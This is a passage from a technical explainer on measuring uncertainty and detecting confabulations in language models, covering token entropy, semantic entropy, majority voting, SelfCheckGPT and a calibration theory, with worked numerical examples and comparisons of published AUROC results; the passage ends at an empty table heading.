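Inference software typically returns log-probabilities at $T = 1$, but vLLM's documentation describes an option to return them after temperature and cut-offs are applied. If DeepSeek produced logits of 3, 2.5 and 1, for example, and the next word were sampled at $T = 0.5$, the entropy calculated from the returned values would be 0.88 nats by default and 0.64 with this option. Published entropies are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same convention.

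Commercial interfaces usually return only the few most probable tokens, and researchers handle the missing ones in different ways. *Don't Blink* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, rescales the top 20 probabilities to add up to 1. Moslonka and colleagues add up the top tokens' contributions to the entropy without rescaling the probabilities.

As with top-k cut-offs, the missing tokens matter most when a model is very uncertain. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 surnames, the true entropy is 6.91 nats. The top 15 tokens alone give 2.71 nats if their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Without rescaling, they give 0.10 nats, which is less than the entropy of the choice between "founded" and "established".

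Users cannot get the probabilities from some models. In mid-2025, Microsoft listed temperature and log-probabilities as unsupported for the reasoning models it hosted, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In a later thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported getting log-probabilities from versions of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, mostly with reasoning switched off. Research on token entropy in reasoning has relied heavily on open models such as Alibaba's Qwen.

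### A detector built on token entropy

Moslonka and colleagues tested how well token entropy detects wrong answers. Their basic score, the entropy production rate, is the mean token entropy of an answer, computed from the top 15 tokens at each position. They also trained a detector that separates each position's entropy into the contributions, $-p \log p$, of the most probable token, the second most probable, and so on. For each of the 15 ranks, the detector takes the average contribution over the answer and also the largest, since a single spike can mark an invented fact. A logistic regression then fits a weight to each of these 30 numbers.

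The researchers trained the detector only on answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested it with four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of 1,333 cases. For comparison, the researchers also ran SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against ten others to the same question. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models.

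| Test | SelfCheckGPT | Entropy production rate | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.70–0.81 | 0.75–0.81 | 0.82–0.86 |
| WebQuestions | 0.59–0.66 | 0.63–0.68 | 0.65–0.73 |
| Missing pages from a financial report | 0.64–0.80 | 0.73–0.91 | 0.82–0.94 |

These scores are useful given how quickly they can be computed. Each takes about 80 microseconds, compared with at least ten seconds for SelfCheckGPT. But on WebQuestions, a second set of factual questions, the scores are not far above chance, and the weights learned on TriviaQA helped much less.

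The financial test is the most relevant to epistemic uncertainty. The researchers wrote 50 questions about an 81-page annual report, and each model answered them with and without the relevant pages. The detector had to identify the answers written without the pages. The parameters and questions were the same in both cases, so the higher entropy came from withholding information. Some of the increase may still reflect uncertainty about wording, because a model with no source to copy from can phrase an answer in more ways.

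Moslonka and colleagues acknowledge that their method can flag uncertainty about style, especially at the start of an answer. It also misses errors the model makes with high confidence.

### Entropy along a chain of reasoning

Long reasoning contains many more choices that have nothing to do with missing facts. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated at $T = 1$ while working on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had more than 0.672, which is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. Entropy was highest at words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", where the argument could change direction, and lowest at word endings and inside formulas and code.

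The researchers then changed the temperature at the high-entropy positions separately from the rest. Lowering it at those positions reduced the model's scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at those positions did far less harm than raising it elsewhere, where a higher temperature could turn the text into nonsense. The spread of probabilities at a word like "however" seems to help the model explore different approaches, so it shouldn't be read as ignorance. Further training on problems with checkable answers mostly preserved which positions had high entropy. In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same before and after this training.

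*Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that averaging entropy over the whole text hides any signal, but the entropy of single tokens is noisy. *ARES* (2025) reports that punctuation and function words often dominate single-token entropy. Averages over a short window of tokens were better at finding the critical points in the reasoning, while longer windows of 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal again.

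Measuring entropy only at the final answer, as *Don't Blink* does for one of its scores, has a different weakness. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin with either of two methods, and each method always leads to its own answer. By the time the model writes the answer, the entropy is zero. Yet if asked again, the model would give the other answer half the time.

Studies disagree about whether entropy distinguishes correct from incorrect reasoning. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) finds lower entropy in correct answers, but also that merely prompting a model to reason step by step lowers its entropy. *ERR+* (2026) finds that entropy falls more sharply in correct solutions across several reasoning models and mathematics benchmarks. But in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), entropy fell at similar rates in correct and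 incorrect solutions when two Qwen models worked on AIME problems. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that the results might conflict because high entropy can mean either productive exploration or confusion, and low entropy can mean either a sound conclusion or early commitment to a wrong one.

Token entropy is therefore easy to compute but a weak signal of epistemic uncertainty, and its meaning depends on its position in the text. High entropy before a date may reflect missing knowledge, while before a connective it usually reflects a choice between ways to continue. *ERR+* also uses falling entropy as a reward in training. A model trained that way might learn to sound decisive whether or not it is right, which would weaken the signal further.

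*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) avoids the problem of wording by measuring the entropy of answers instead of tokens. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote one solution to each of 300 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Zhao split each solution into steps. After each step, the model finished the solution five times at $T = 0.7$, and Zhao computed the entropy of the five final answers. Zhao called a solution monotone if this entropy never rose from one step to the next.

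The model got 68.8% of the 221 monotone solutions right, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last was almost uncorrelated with correctness (−0.06). Zhao concludes that the shape of the entropy path matters more than the size of the drop. Monotone solutions were also more often correct at other sampling temperatures and in a second model, Mistral-7B.

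The size of the effect is less certain. Three more runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 percentage points, well below the original 21.9. On all 1,319 GSM8K problems, the gap was 11.5 points. The model's implied accuracy in that full run was about 89.5%, compared with 63% in the first run. A random sample of 300 problems would almost never differ that much from the full set, so something else must have changed between the runs, and the gap from the full set is probably more reliable. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the gap was 33.3 points.

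The contrast between shape and size may also come partly from easy problems. If all five completions agree after every step, the entropy stays at zero, so the solution counts as monotone but has no total drop. This would help explain why correct solutions had a slightly smaller average drop than incorrect ones (0.59 versus 0.68 nats). When Zhao controlled for difficulty, using the agreement among three complete solutions to each problem, monotone solutions still had about 2.4 times the odds of being right.

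Monotonicity alone ranks individual answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.591 in the first run. Preferring solutions with fewer steps did about as well on a measure that averages the error rate over every possible cut-off. Zhao also sampled three complete solutions to each problem, took the majority answer and kept the 221 problems with the most agreement. The model got 70.6% of those right, slightly more than the 68.8% for monotone solutions, and used about 830 tokens per problem instead of roughly 1,500.

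## Repeated answers compared by meaning

Zhao's entropy of final answers is a simple case of a wider approach, which samples several complete answers to one question and measures how much they differ in meaning. The best-known method is designed to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they depend on something irrelevant such as the seed of the random number generator. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of asking a language model about the target of sotorasib, a lung-cancer drug. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes correctly names the mutant protein KRAS G12C and sometimes confabulates a different mutant, KRAS G12D.

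Many wrong answers are systematic. A model that has picked up a common misconception from its training text can repeat it every time. Farquhar and colleagues treat such errors as a separate problem from confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers. Anyone can look for a confabulation by asking the question again and checking whether the meaning of the answer changes, but it can change only if the sampling is random.

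### How semantic entropy works

Three of the four researchers introduced semantic entropy in 2023 as an estimate of the entropy of the answer distribution. In their 2024 version, a model answers the same question ten times at $T = 1$, with a top-k cut-off of 50 tokens and a top-p cut-off of 0.9. It also answers once at $T = 0.1$, and the researchers grade this nearly greedy answer as right or wrong.

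A second program then sorts the ten answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a mutant protein", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these answers go into different groups. The comparison includes the question, because "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

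To save time, the program compares each new answer with only the first member of each group, and starts a new group if none matches. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. They also tested DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained for that task.

The probability of a group $c$ is the total probability of all the answers $y$ that belong to it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over groups:

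$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

In practice, the estimate adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and divides by the total for all the sampled answers. The researchers length-normalise the probabilities first, although they concede this has little theoretical justification. A discrete version uses the share of answers in each group, $n_c/n$, instead of the probabilities. It needs only the text of the answers, and it detected errors about as well.

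Suppose that six of ten answers name KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D and one names some other protein (these counts are invented). The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

This is the entropy of about 2.5 equally likely meanings. If all ten answers had meant the same thing, it would have been zero.

Grouping removes exactly the part of the entropy that comes from wording. Since each text belongs to one group, the entropy over texts splits into two terms:

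$$H(\text{text}) = SE + \sum_c P(c)\, H(\text{text} \mid c).$$

If all ten answers are worded differently, the entropy over texts is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. Of this, 0.90 is semantic entropy and the other 1.40 is variation in how the model words each meaning. In the earlier Lego example, the choice between 1932 and 1934 would count toward semantic entropy, and the choice between "founded" and "established" toward variation in wording.

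### The study of 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All six are now several generations old. The test used 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and elementary mathematics. When a dataset supplied a passage containing the answer, the researchers withheld it because the models made too few errors to study when they had it. GPT-4 graded the answers against reference answers.

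P(True), one of the comparison methods, prompts the model with a list of its own sampled answers followed by its most probable answer, and has it label that answer true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true". The prompt includes up to 20 graded examples where they fit. Embedding regression, another comparison method, trains a simple classifier to predict from the model's final hidden state whether its answer is right. The table gives averages over the 30 pairs of models and datasets.

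| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy (over texts) | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's averages for the three model families and for the different sizes all lay between 0.78 and 0.81.

The test counted every kind of error, including those a model repeats each time, so Farquhar and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations made up a large share of the errors, because embedding regression did worse even though it can in principle detect other kinds too. That inference is weaker, because the regression was trained on only 400 graded examples and might have done better with more.

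Longer texts need extra steps. A model that rewrites a sentence of a biography may describe the person's family one time and their profession the next, which shows uncertainty about the order of the facts rather than the facts themselves. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and split the texts into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were wrong. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer and answered each question three more times. The score for a claim was the average semantic entropy over its six questions, with the original claim counted among the answers.

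This score had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly ahead only after the researchers discarded the 20% of claims that each method rated most doubtful. The sample is small, but the result suggests that variation between answers can reveal errors that asking the model directly misses.

GPT-4 often declined to answer these questions, so the researchers added a rule. If more than half the answers to a question contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear", they set that question's entropy to the maximum. Without the rule, three answers that said "unknown" would have formed one group and the original claim another. The entropy would have been about 0.56 nats, compared with a maximum of 1.39 for four answers, even though the model had declined to answer every time.

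Farquhar and colleagues say they do not distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For a question with one right answer, high semantic entropy is good evidence of missing knowledge in the loose sense, since a model that could retrieve the answer would usually repeat it. If a question has several right answers, a model that can retrieve them all can have equally high entropy. In the strict sense, the method can't isolate epistemic uncertainty, because every answer comes from the same network.

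### Mistakes in grouping

Grouping the answers incorrectly makes the entropy misleading. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the program put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged the question. Farquhar and colleagues describe the opposite mistake in a blog post about the study. When the question was what encephalitis inflames, the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer.

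McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared automatic grouping with a person's judgement, using GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 short questions. When the person judged that all the answers to a question meant the same thing, a DeBERTa model wrongly separated about 11% of the pairs of answers, and GPT-4o-mini itself wrongly separated about 20%. In a set of ten answers that all mean the same thing, setting one apart separates 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%, and raises the semantic entropy from zero to 0.33 nats.

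### What later comparisons found

Later studies give conflicting results on how semantic entropy compares with other methods. McCabe and colleagues compared eleven methods on models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, ranking them by how often each had a higher AUROC than the others. Semantic entropy shared places 7 to 11 with several other methods, including a simple count of the groups. Entropy over texts came third or fourth, although it had done much worse than semantic entropy in the 2024 study. The ranking does not show how large the AUROC differences were, so the practical differences may be small.

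Two methods that replace strict groups with degrees of similarity were among the best. One of them, EigV, treats the $n$ answers as points in a network and links each pair with a weight between 0 and 1, the average of the probabilities that each answer entails the other. It then computes

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_i),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the weights. If the answers fall into clean groups, each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and all the other eigenvalues are 1, so $U$ is the number of groups. For two answers with similarity $s$, it works out as $2/(1+s)$. The two BSkyB answers entail each other in one direction only, so $s$ is about 0.5, and EigV counts them as 1.33 meanings instead of 2.

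The other method, kernel language entropy, also begins with a weighted network but computes a form of entropy from quantum physics. In the version that McCabe and colleagues tested, the BSkyB pair would have a weight of 1.5 out of 2, while two contradictory answers would have 0. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method gives the same result as semantic entropy if only answers in the same group are linked.

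*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 21 methods and ranked EigV and Deg best overall. Deg uses the average similarity between answers. The ranking combines seven measures and doesn't show the large differences between models. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA for two small models that answered without writing out any reasoning.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
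|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Sequence probability | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Deg | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The methods that compare several answers did far better than the others for the Llama model but worse for the Qwen model, so a developer who chose a method by testing it on one model would choose badly for the other. Ou and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models are better at assessing their own answers. P(True) also improved with size in that family, from 0.65 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Farquhar and colleagues had seen a similar trend and expected P(True) to become more competitive in very capable models.

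Across all four small models, semantic entropy scored between 0.70 and 0.81 on TriviaQA, roughly in line with the 2024 average. It scored between 0.46 and 0.60 on school mathematics (GSM8K), and was again close to chance on programming tasks for three of the models. The mathematics test was unusual in that the models had to answer without any working and got most of the problems wrong. The grouping is a likely cause of the low programming scores, because two programs can do the same thing with entirely different code, and an entailment model trained on ordinary sentences is poorly suited to recognising that.

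Two other studies report low scores. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for an approximation of SelfCheckGPT, compared with 0.825 for its own detector, which combines 31 features. These figures come from the developers of a rival method, so they may understate how well the older methods can perform. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models often assert with confidence.

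Grading by shared words, which Santilli and colleagues criticised, has also made hallucination detectors look better than they are. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the detectors' performance dropped steeply when a language model graded the answers for factual accuracy instead. GPT-4 did the grading for the main results of the 2024 study, so they don't have this problem.

### Scoring a question and scoring an answer

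Semantic entropy is calculated for a question, so every answer to that question has the same value. In the sotorasib example, a user who receives the correct "KRAS G12C" and a user who receives the wrong "KRAS G12D" would both see 0.90 nats. *SIMBA UQ* (Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty, the variability of a model's answers to a question, from confidence, the probability that a particular answer is correct.

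The same ten samples can provide a score for each answer and a score for the question as a whole. Each of the six G12C answers matches five of the other nine, so it scores 0.56. Each of the three G12D answers matches two of the other nine and scores 0.22, and the remaining answer matches none and scores zero. The question's score is the average over all ten answers, 0.40.

#### Majority voting

Self-consistency, a widely used way to improve reasoning, relies on agreement of this kind. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the software extracts the final answer from each and picks the most common one. Voting can produce the right answer even if most of the solutions are wrong. If 40% of a model's solutions reach the right answer and six different wrong answers get 10% each, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer.

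The winning answer's share of the vote also serves as a measure of confidence. Unlike entropy, it ignores how the losing votes are distributed. If the winning answer has 60% of the vote, the other 40% might all go to one answer, for an entropy of 0.67 nats, or be split evenly among four, for 1.23 nats. The winning share is the same in both cases, but entropy indicates more uncertainty in the second.

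*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the entropy of final answers on more recent models, with five samples per problem. The AUROC on synthetic arithmetic problems was 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.90 for DeepSeek R1, and on MATH-500 it was 0.82 and 0.76, respectively.

These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the study labelled a problem unreliable if even one of the five answers was wrong. When a problem has only one right answer, any disagreement between samples means at least one is wrong, so the problem is labelled unreliable. If five correct answers always count as identical, every reliable problem has zero entropy, and entropy misses an unreliable problem only when all five samples give the same wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.82 would imply that this happened on about 37% of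 the unreliable problems. To catch such cases, Chaudhury and colleagues also had the model repeatedly rank its own solutions, and treated an unstable ranking as a sign of unreliability.

#### Checking single claims

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, applies the idea of agreement to longer texts. The model writes one response to be checked and $N$ further responses to the same prompt. Each sentence $s$ of the first response is then compared with each of the others. One version uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that a response $R_j$ contradicts the sentence, and takes the average:

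$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(R_j \text{ contradicts } s).$$

A sentence with a high score is more likely to be invented. Other versions compare the words of the texts or use a language model to judge whether the response supports the sentence.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims. For each claim, an entailment model sorts 25 other responses into those that support it, those that contradict it and those that do neither, and the score is the entropy over these three groups. This loses some of the information in the SelfCheckGPT score. If all 25 responses contradicted the claim, the entropy would be zero and the claim would seem certain, just as if all 25 had supported it.

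The usual test for SelfCheckGPT is a set of 238 biographical passages by GPT-3.5, in which human annotators marked 73% of the 1,908 sentences as inaccurate to some degree. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) found in *SelfCheck-Eval* that methods of this type worked well on those passages but had trouble with GPT-4o's solutions to 998 AIME problems, where they were good at detecting wrong solutions but poor at confirming correct ones. Recognising correct solutions is the more demanding test here, because 86% of the solutions were at least partly wrong and a detector could have been right that often by rejecting everything.

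Muhammed and colleagues explain why comparing whole solutions is difficult. Two solutions can share nearly all their steps and differ only in the last, so they look alike even though their answers conflict. Two others can reach the same correct answer by unrelated methods. Voting avoids both problems because it compares only final answers, but it can't detect a faulty argument that reaches a correct result.

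#### Scores based on similarity

Bhattacharjya and colleagues treat many of these methods as variations on one procedure, which is to sample several answers, compute the similarity of every pair, and combine the similarities into a confidence for each answer. The simplest combination is the average used in the sotorasib example. They sample at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5 so that the answers are likely to vary.

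Their similarity measures compare words rather than meanings. One of them, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of words that two answers share by the number of different words in both. It can therefore be used on database queries and summaries, where entailment is hard to judge, but it can fail badly on short factual answers. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" contradict each other, but they share three of their five different words, so their similarity is 0.6. "It inhibits the G12C mutant of KRAS" agrees with the first answer, but their similarity is only 0.22.

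Two further versions learn from graded examples how similarity relates to correctness. One trains a standard classifier, a random forest, with the similarities as its inputs. The other uses Bayes' rule. It starts with the overall chance $p_0$ that an answer is right and multiplies the odds by a factor for each similarity $s_k$ between that answer and another sample:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_m)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_m)} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \prod_{k=1}^{m} \frac{P(s_k \mid \text{right})}{P(s_k \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

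The formula assumes that the similarities are independent given whether the answer is right. Bhattacharjya and colleagues make this assumption to keep the calculation tractable, but it can make the result overconfident. Suppose that $p_0$ is 0.5 and that each of nine similarities is twice as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. The odds that the answer is right are then $2^9$, or 512, to 1, which gives a confidence of 99.8%. But if the nine other samples all repeat the same common error, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine.

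### How much a few samples can miss

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much compute as a single answer, including the comparisons between answers. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes probes that avoid most of this computation by predicting semantic entropy from the network's hidden states in one pass. Most other methods reduce computation by taking only five or ten samples, which can easily miss an alternative answer.

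If a model's top answer has a probability of 0.9, ten samples will all give that answer about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The estimated entropy is then zero, although the true value is at least 0.33 nats. With five samples, all of them give the top answer 59% of the time. Even a top answer with a probability of 0.74 produces ten identical samples about one time in twenty.

Ten samples are enough to identify a question on which the model is guessing, but not to distinguish moderate from high certainty. A top answer with a probability of 0.3 would almost never appear ten times in a row. An answer with a probability of 0.99 would do so about 90% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.9 about 35% of the time. This may explain why Farquhar and colleagues recommend about five samples for detecting errors, while other researchers find that ten give a poor estimate of the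 entropy.

At the other extreme, the discrete estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples. If a model asked for Adam Kalai's birthday gave every day of the year the same probability, the true entropy would be 5.90 nats, but the estimate from ten answers could be at most 2.30. A model choosing among only 30 dates would often produce nearly the same estimate.

The discrete estimate is too low on average, which McCabe and colleagues confirmed by comparing estimates from ten answers with estimates from 100. They borrowed a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of unseen species. If $f_1$ meanings appear exactly once in a sample of $n$ answers, the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of all meanings seen so far is $1 - f_1/n$.

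With groups of 6, 3 and 1, this share is 0.9. The established Chao–Shen estimator multiplies the observed proportions by 0.9 and gives extra weight to rare groups, which a sample is most likely to miss. Here it raises the estimated entropy from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. McCabe and colleagues' version also uses EigV, and on a set of biology questions it more than halved the mean squared error for all five models. It can overcorrect when a very rare meaning appears among the first ten answers.

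The Chao–Shen correction has no effect when all ten answers agree. No meaning has appeared exactly once, so the formula estimates that the sample covers every meaning, and the entropy stays at zero. The correction therefore does not help in the 35% of cases in which an answer with a 90% probability looks certain.

The error of a vote share has a simple formula. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, consider an answer that the model gives with probability $p$ and that receives a share $\hat p$ of $n$ votes. Let $r$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected squared difference between the vote share and the truth is

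$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - r)^2\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p - r)^2.$$

The first term is the estimation error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. The second is the model error, which doesn't depend on sampling. In the invented DEEPSEEK example, the wrong answer "2" has a probability of 0.57. With ten samples, the estimation error is about 0.025, so the vote share is typically about 16 percentage points away from 0.57. With 100 samples, the typical distance falls to 5 points. The model error is 0.32 in both cases, because taking more samples gives a better estimate of the model's preference for "2" but doesn't change that preference.

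Halving the typical estimation error takes four times as many samples. Token probabilities can sometimes reduce the number needed. Anyone who can see them needs only one draw of "2" to read off its exact probability, 0.57. The usual estimate of semantic entropy loses this information because it divides by the total probability of the sampled answers. If ten samples are all the same text, which has probability 0.9, the division turns 0.9 into 1 and hides the 10% probability of other texts.

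Zhou and colleagues propose a method that keeps this information. It adds up the probabilities of the distinct sampled solutions that lead to an answer, without dividing by the total, and discards solutions with very low probability. In theory, the estimation error then falls exponentially with the number of samples, but it falls quickly only if a few solutions account for most of an answer's probability. If 1,000 equally likely solutions lead to the same answer, ten samples cover at most 1% of its probability. Even so, on four sets of mathematics problems, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary voting with at most half as many samples.

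## Why answer frequencies can match accuracy at temperature 1

Because a base model learns only to predict text, there is reason to expect that how often it gives an answer at $T = 1$ will match how often that answer is right. In general, the two frequencies need not match.

For each token, training penalises the model by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token at $T = 1$. Suppose the model can't tell certain passages apart, and 70% of them continue with one token and 30% with another. If the model gives the more common token probability $q$ and the other $1-q$, its average penalty is $-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.7$. If training reaches this minimum, sampling at $T = 1$ produces the more common token 70% of the time, which is also how often that token is correct. Sampling at $T = 0.5$ would produce it about 84% of the time and at $T = 2$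 about 60%, but it would still be correct 70% of the time.

Once training has reached its minimum, no other temperature can lower the loss on the training text. Multiplying the weights of the network's last layer by a constant scales all the logits, just as a temperature does, so training would already have found any such improvement. Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to $1/T$ to zero at $T = 1$ gives

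$$\mathbb{E}[z_{\text{next}}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i z_i\Big].$$

On average, the token that really comes next has the same logit as a token that the model draws for itself.

Whole answers are also simplest to analyze at $T = 1$, because sampling one token at a time at other temperatures distorts their probabilities, as in the earlier birthday example.

But the loss is a sum over tokens, and nothing in training identifies which strings mean the same thing, so it is surprising if the frequency of a meaning matches its accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) offers an explanation of why the two should match and tests it on dozens of models.

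### Confidence as a share of answers

Their account starts with a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question and a response and returns one of a finite set of answers, ignoring the wording. For mathematics, $B$ can usually be a few lines of code that extract the final number. For trivia, a second language model extracts a short answer and judges which answers agree.

Applying $B$ to everything the model might write gives the answer distribution $\pi_x$ for a question $x$. The semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely answer, $k^*$, which researchers estimate by the winning answer's share of the vote. The model is calibrated in this sense if its top answers are right as often as this confidence implies, so that for every confidence level $c$,

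$$P\big(k^* \text{ is correct} \mid \pi_x(k^*) = c\big) = c.$$

### The 70% and 60% example

Nakkiran and colleagues ask what would happen if a model were 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Someone could lower its loss by making it less confident. Take every string that expresses the top answer, multiply its probability by $e^\tau$, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. For confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the average loss changes by

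$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau.$$

The logarithm comes from the rescaling. The term $a\tau$ appears because the correct answer's probability gets the extra factor only when it is the top answer, which happens in a fraction $a$ of cases. At $\tau = 0$ the function's slope is $c - a$, here 0.1, so a slightly negative $\tau$ reduces the loss. The best $\tau$ multiplies the probabilities of the top answer's strings by about 0.64 before rescaling, which lowers the confidence to exactly 60% and saves 0.023 nats per question.

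If $c$ and $a$ are equal, the slope is zero, and because the function is convex, no value of $\tau$ lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues generalize this calculation by allowing a different $\tau$ at each level of confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no reweighting of this kind lowers its average loss. The theorem holds for any model, any set of questions and any collapsing function. They also prove an approximate version, in which nearly calibrated models are those whose average loss can be lowered only slightly by such reweighting.

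The theorem doesn't show that real models are calibrated. A 0.023-nat reduction in loss is small compared with the loss on a whole answer (1.86 nats for the seven-token Lego sentence), so whether training achieves it is an empirical question.

### What the model has to predict

The rest of the argument is about whether training can find such improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model has already made every improvement it can easily learn. They take this assumption from earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues, who proved a weaker result about small networks. The assumption seems plausible because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor of anything.

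But a reweighting of whole answers may not be easy to learn, because the model has to carry it out one token at a time. Suppose that a model asked for the capital of France starts with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's" 50% and "Rome" 10%, and that "It's" leads to Paris in 60% of cases. Its confidence in Paris is then $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6$, or 70%. To bring this down to 60%, the model must multiply each first token's probability by

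$$1 - g + g\,e^{\tau},$$

where $g$ is the chance that the response will end up meaning Paris after that token. The factors are 0.64 for "Paris", 0.79 for "It's" and 1 for "Rome". After rescaling, the three probabilities are about 34%, 52% and 13%. If the model goes on to write "It's", it must make another adjustment at the next token.

The model therefore needs to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to reach each answer, and to update that prediction as it writes. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these predictions, a small circuit on top of the network could carry out the reweighting, but not that training would find the circuit. Of the three steps in the argument from self-prediction to calibration, only the equivalence between calibration and loss is rigorously proved. The other two are supported by proofs of weaker statements.

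Researchers can check this condition without knowing any correct answers, because it concerns only the model's own behaviour. For example, a model that correctly predicts it will answer "Rome" 30% of the time satisfies the condition, whatever the capital of France is.

They did so with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original network unchanged. For each problem in GSM8K, they sampled 50 responses from a base model and kept only the final answers. They then trained an adapter to produce such answers immediately after the question, without any working. On 2,000 further problems, they measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's actual answer distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals the adapter's loss minus the model's semantic entropy.

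The test covered five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each answering in three styles. When an adapter predicted the answers well, the model was also well calibrated. Adapters predicted poorly and calibration errors were large when the models reasoned step by step, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

These 15 cases come from one model family and one dataset. Most of the contrast is between step-by-step and direct answers, which differ in many ways besides predictability. The smallest model is more informative because the larger models answered in the same style and were calibrated. An adapter like this could supply a confidence score without repeated sampling, though the researchers used it only to test their theory.

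### Tests on base models

The main experiments consisted of more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions from one of four datasets: GSM8K, the harder mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct-2, the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult for older OpenAI models. The models saw five worked examples, then answered each question 50 times at $T = 1$. They answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after step-by-step reasoning.

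| Model | Style | Result |
|---|---|---|
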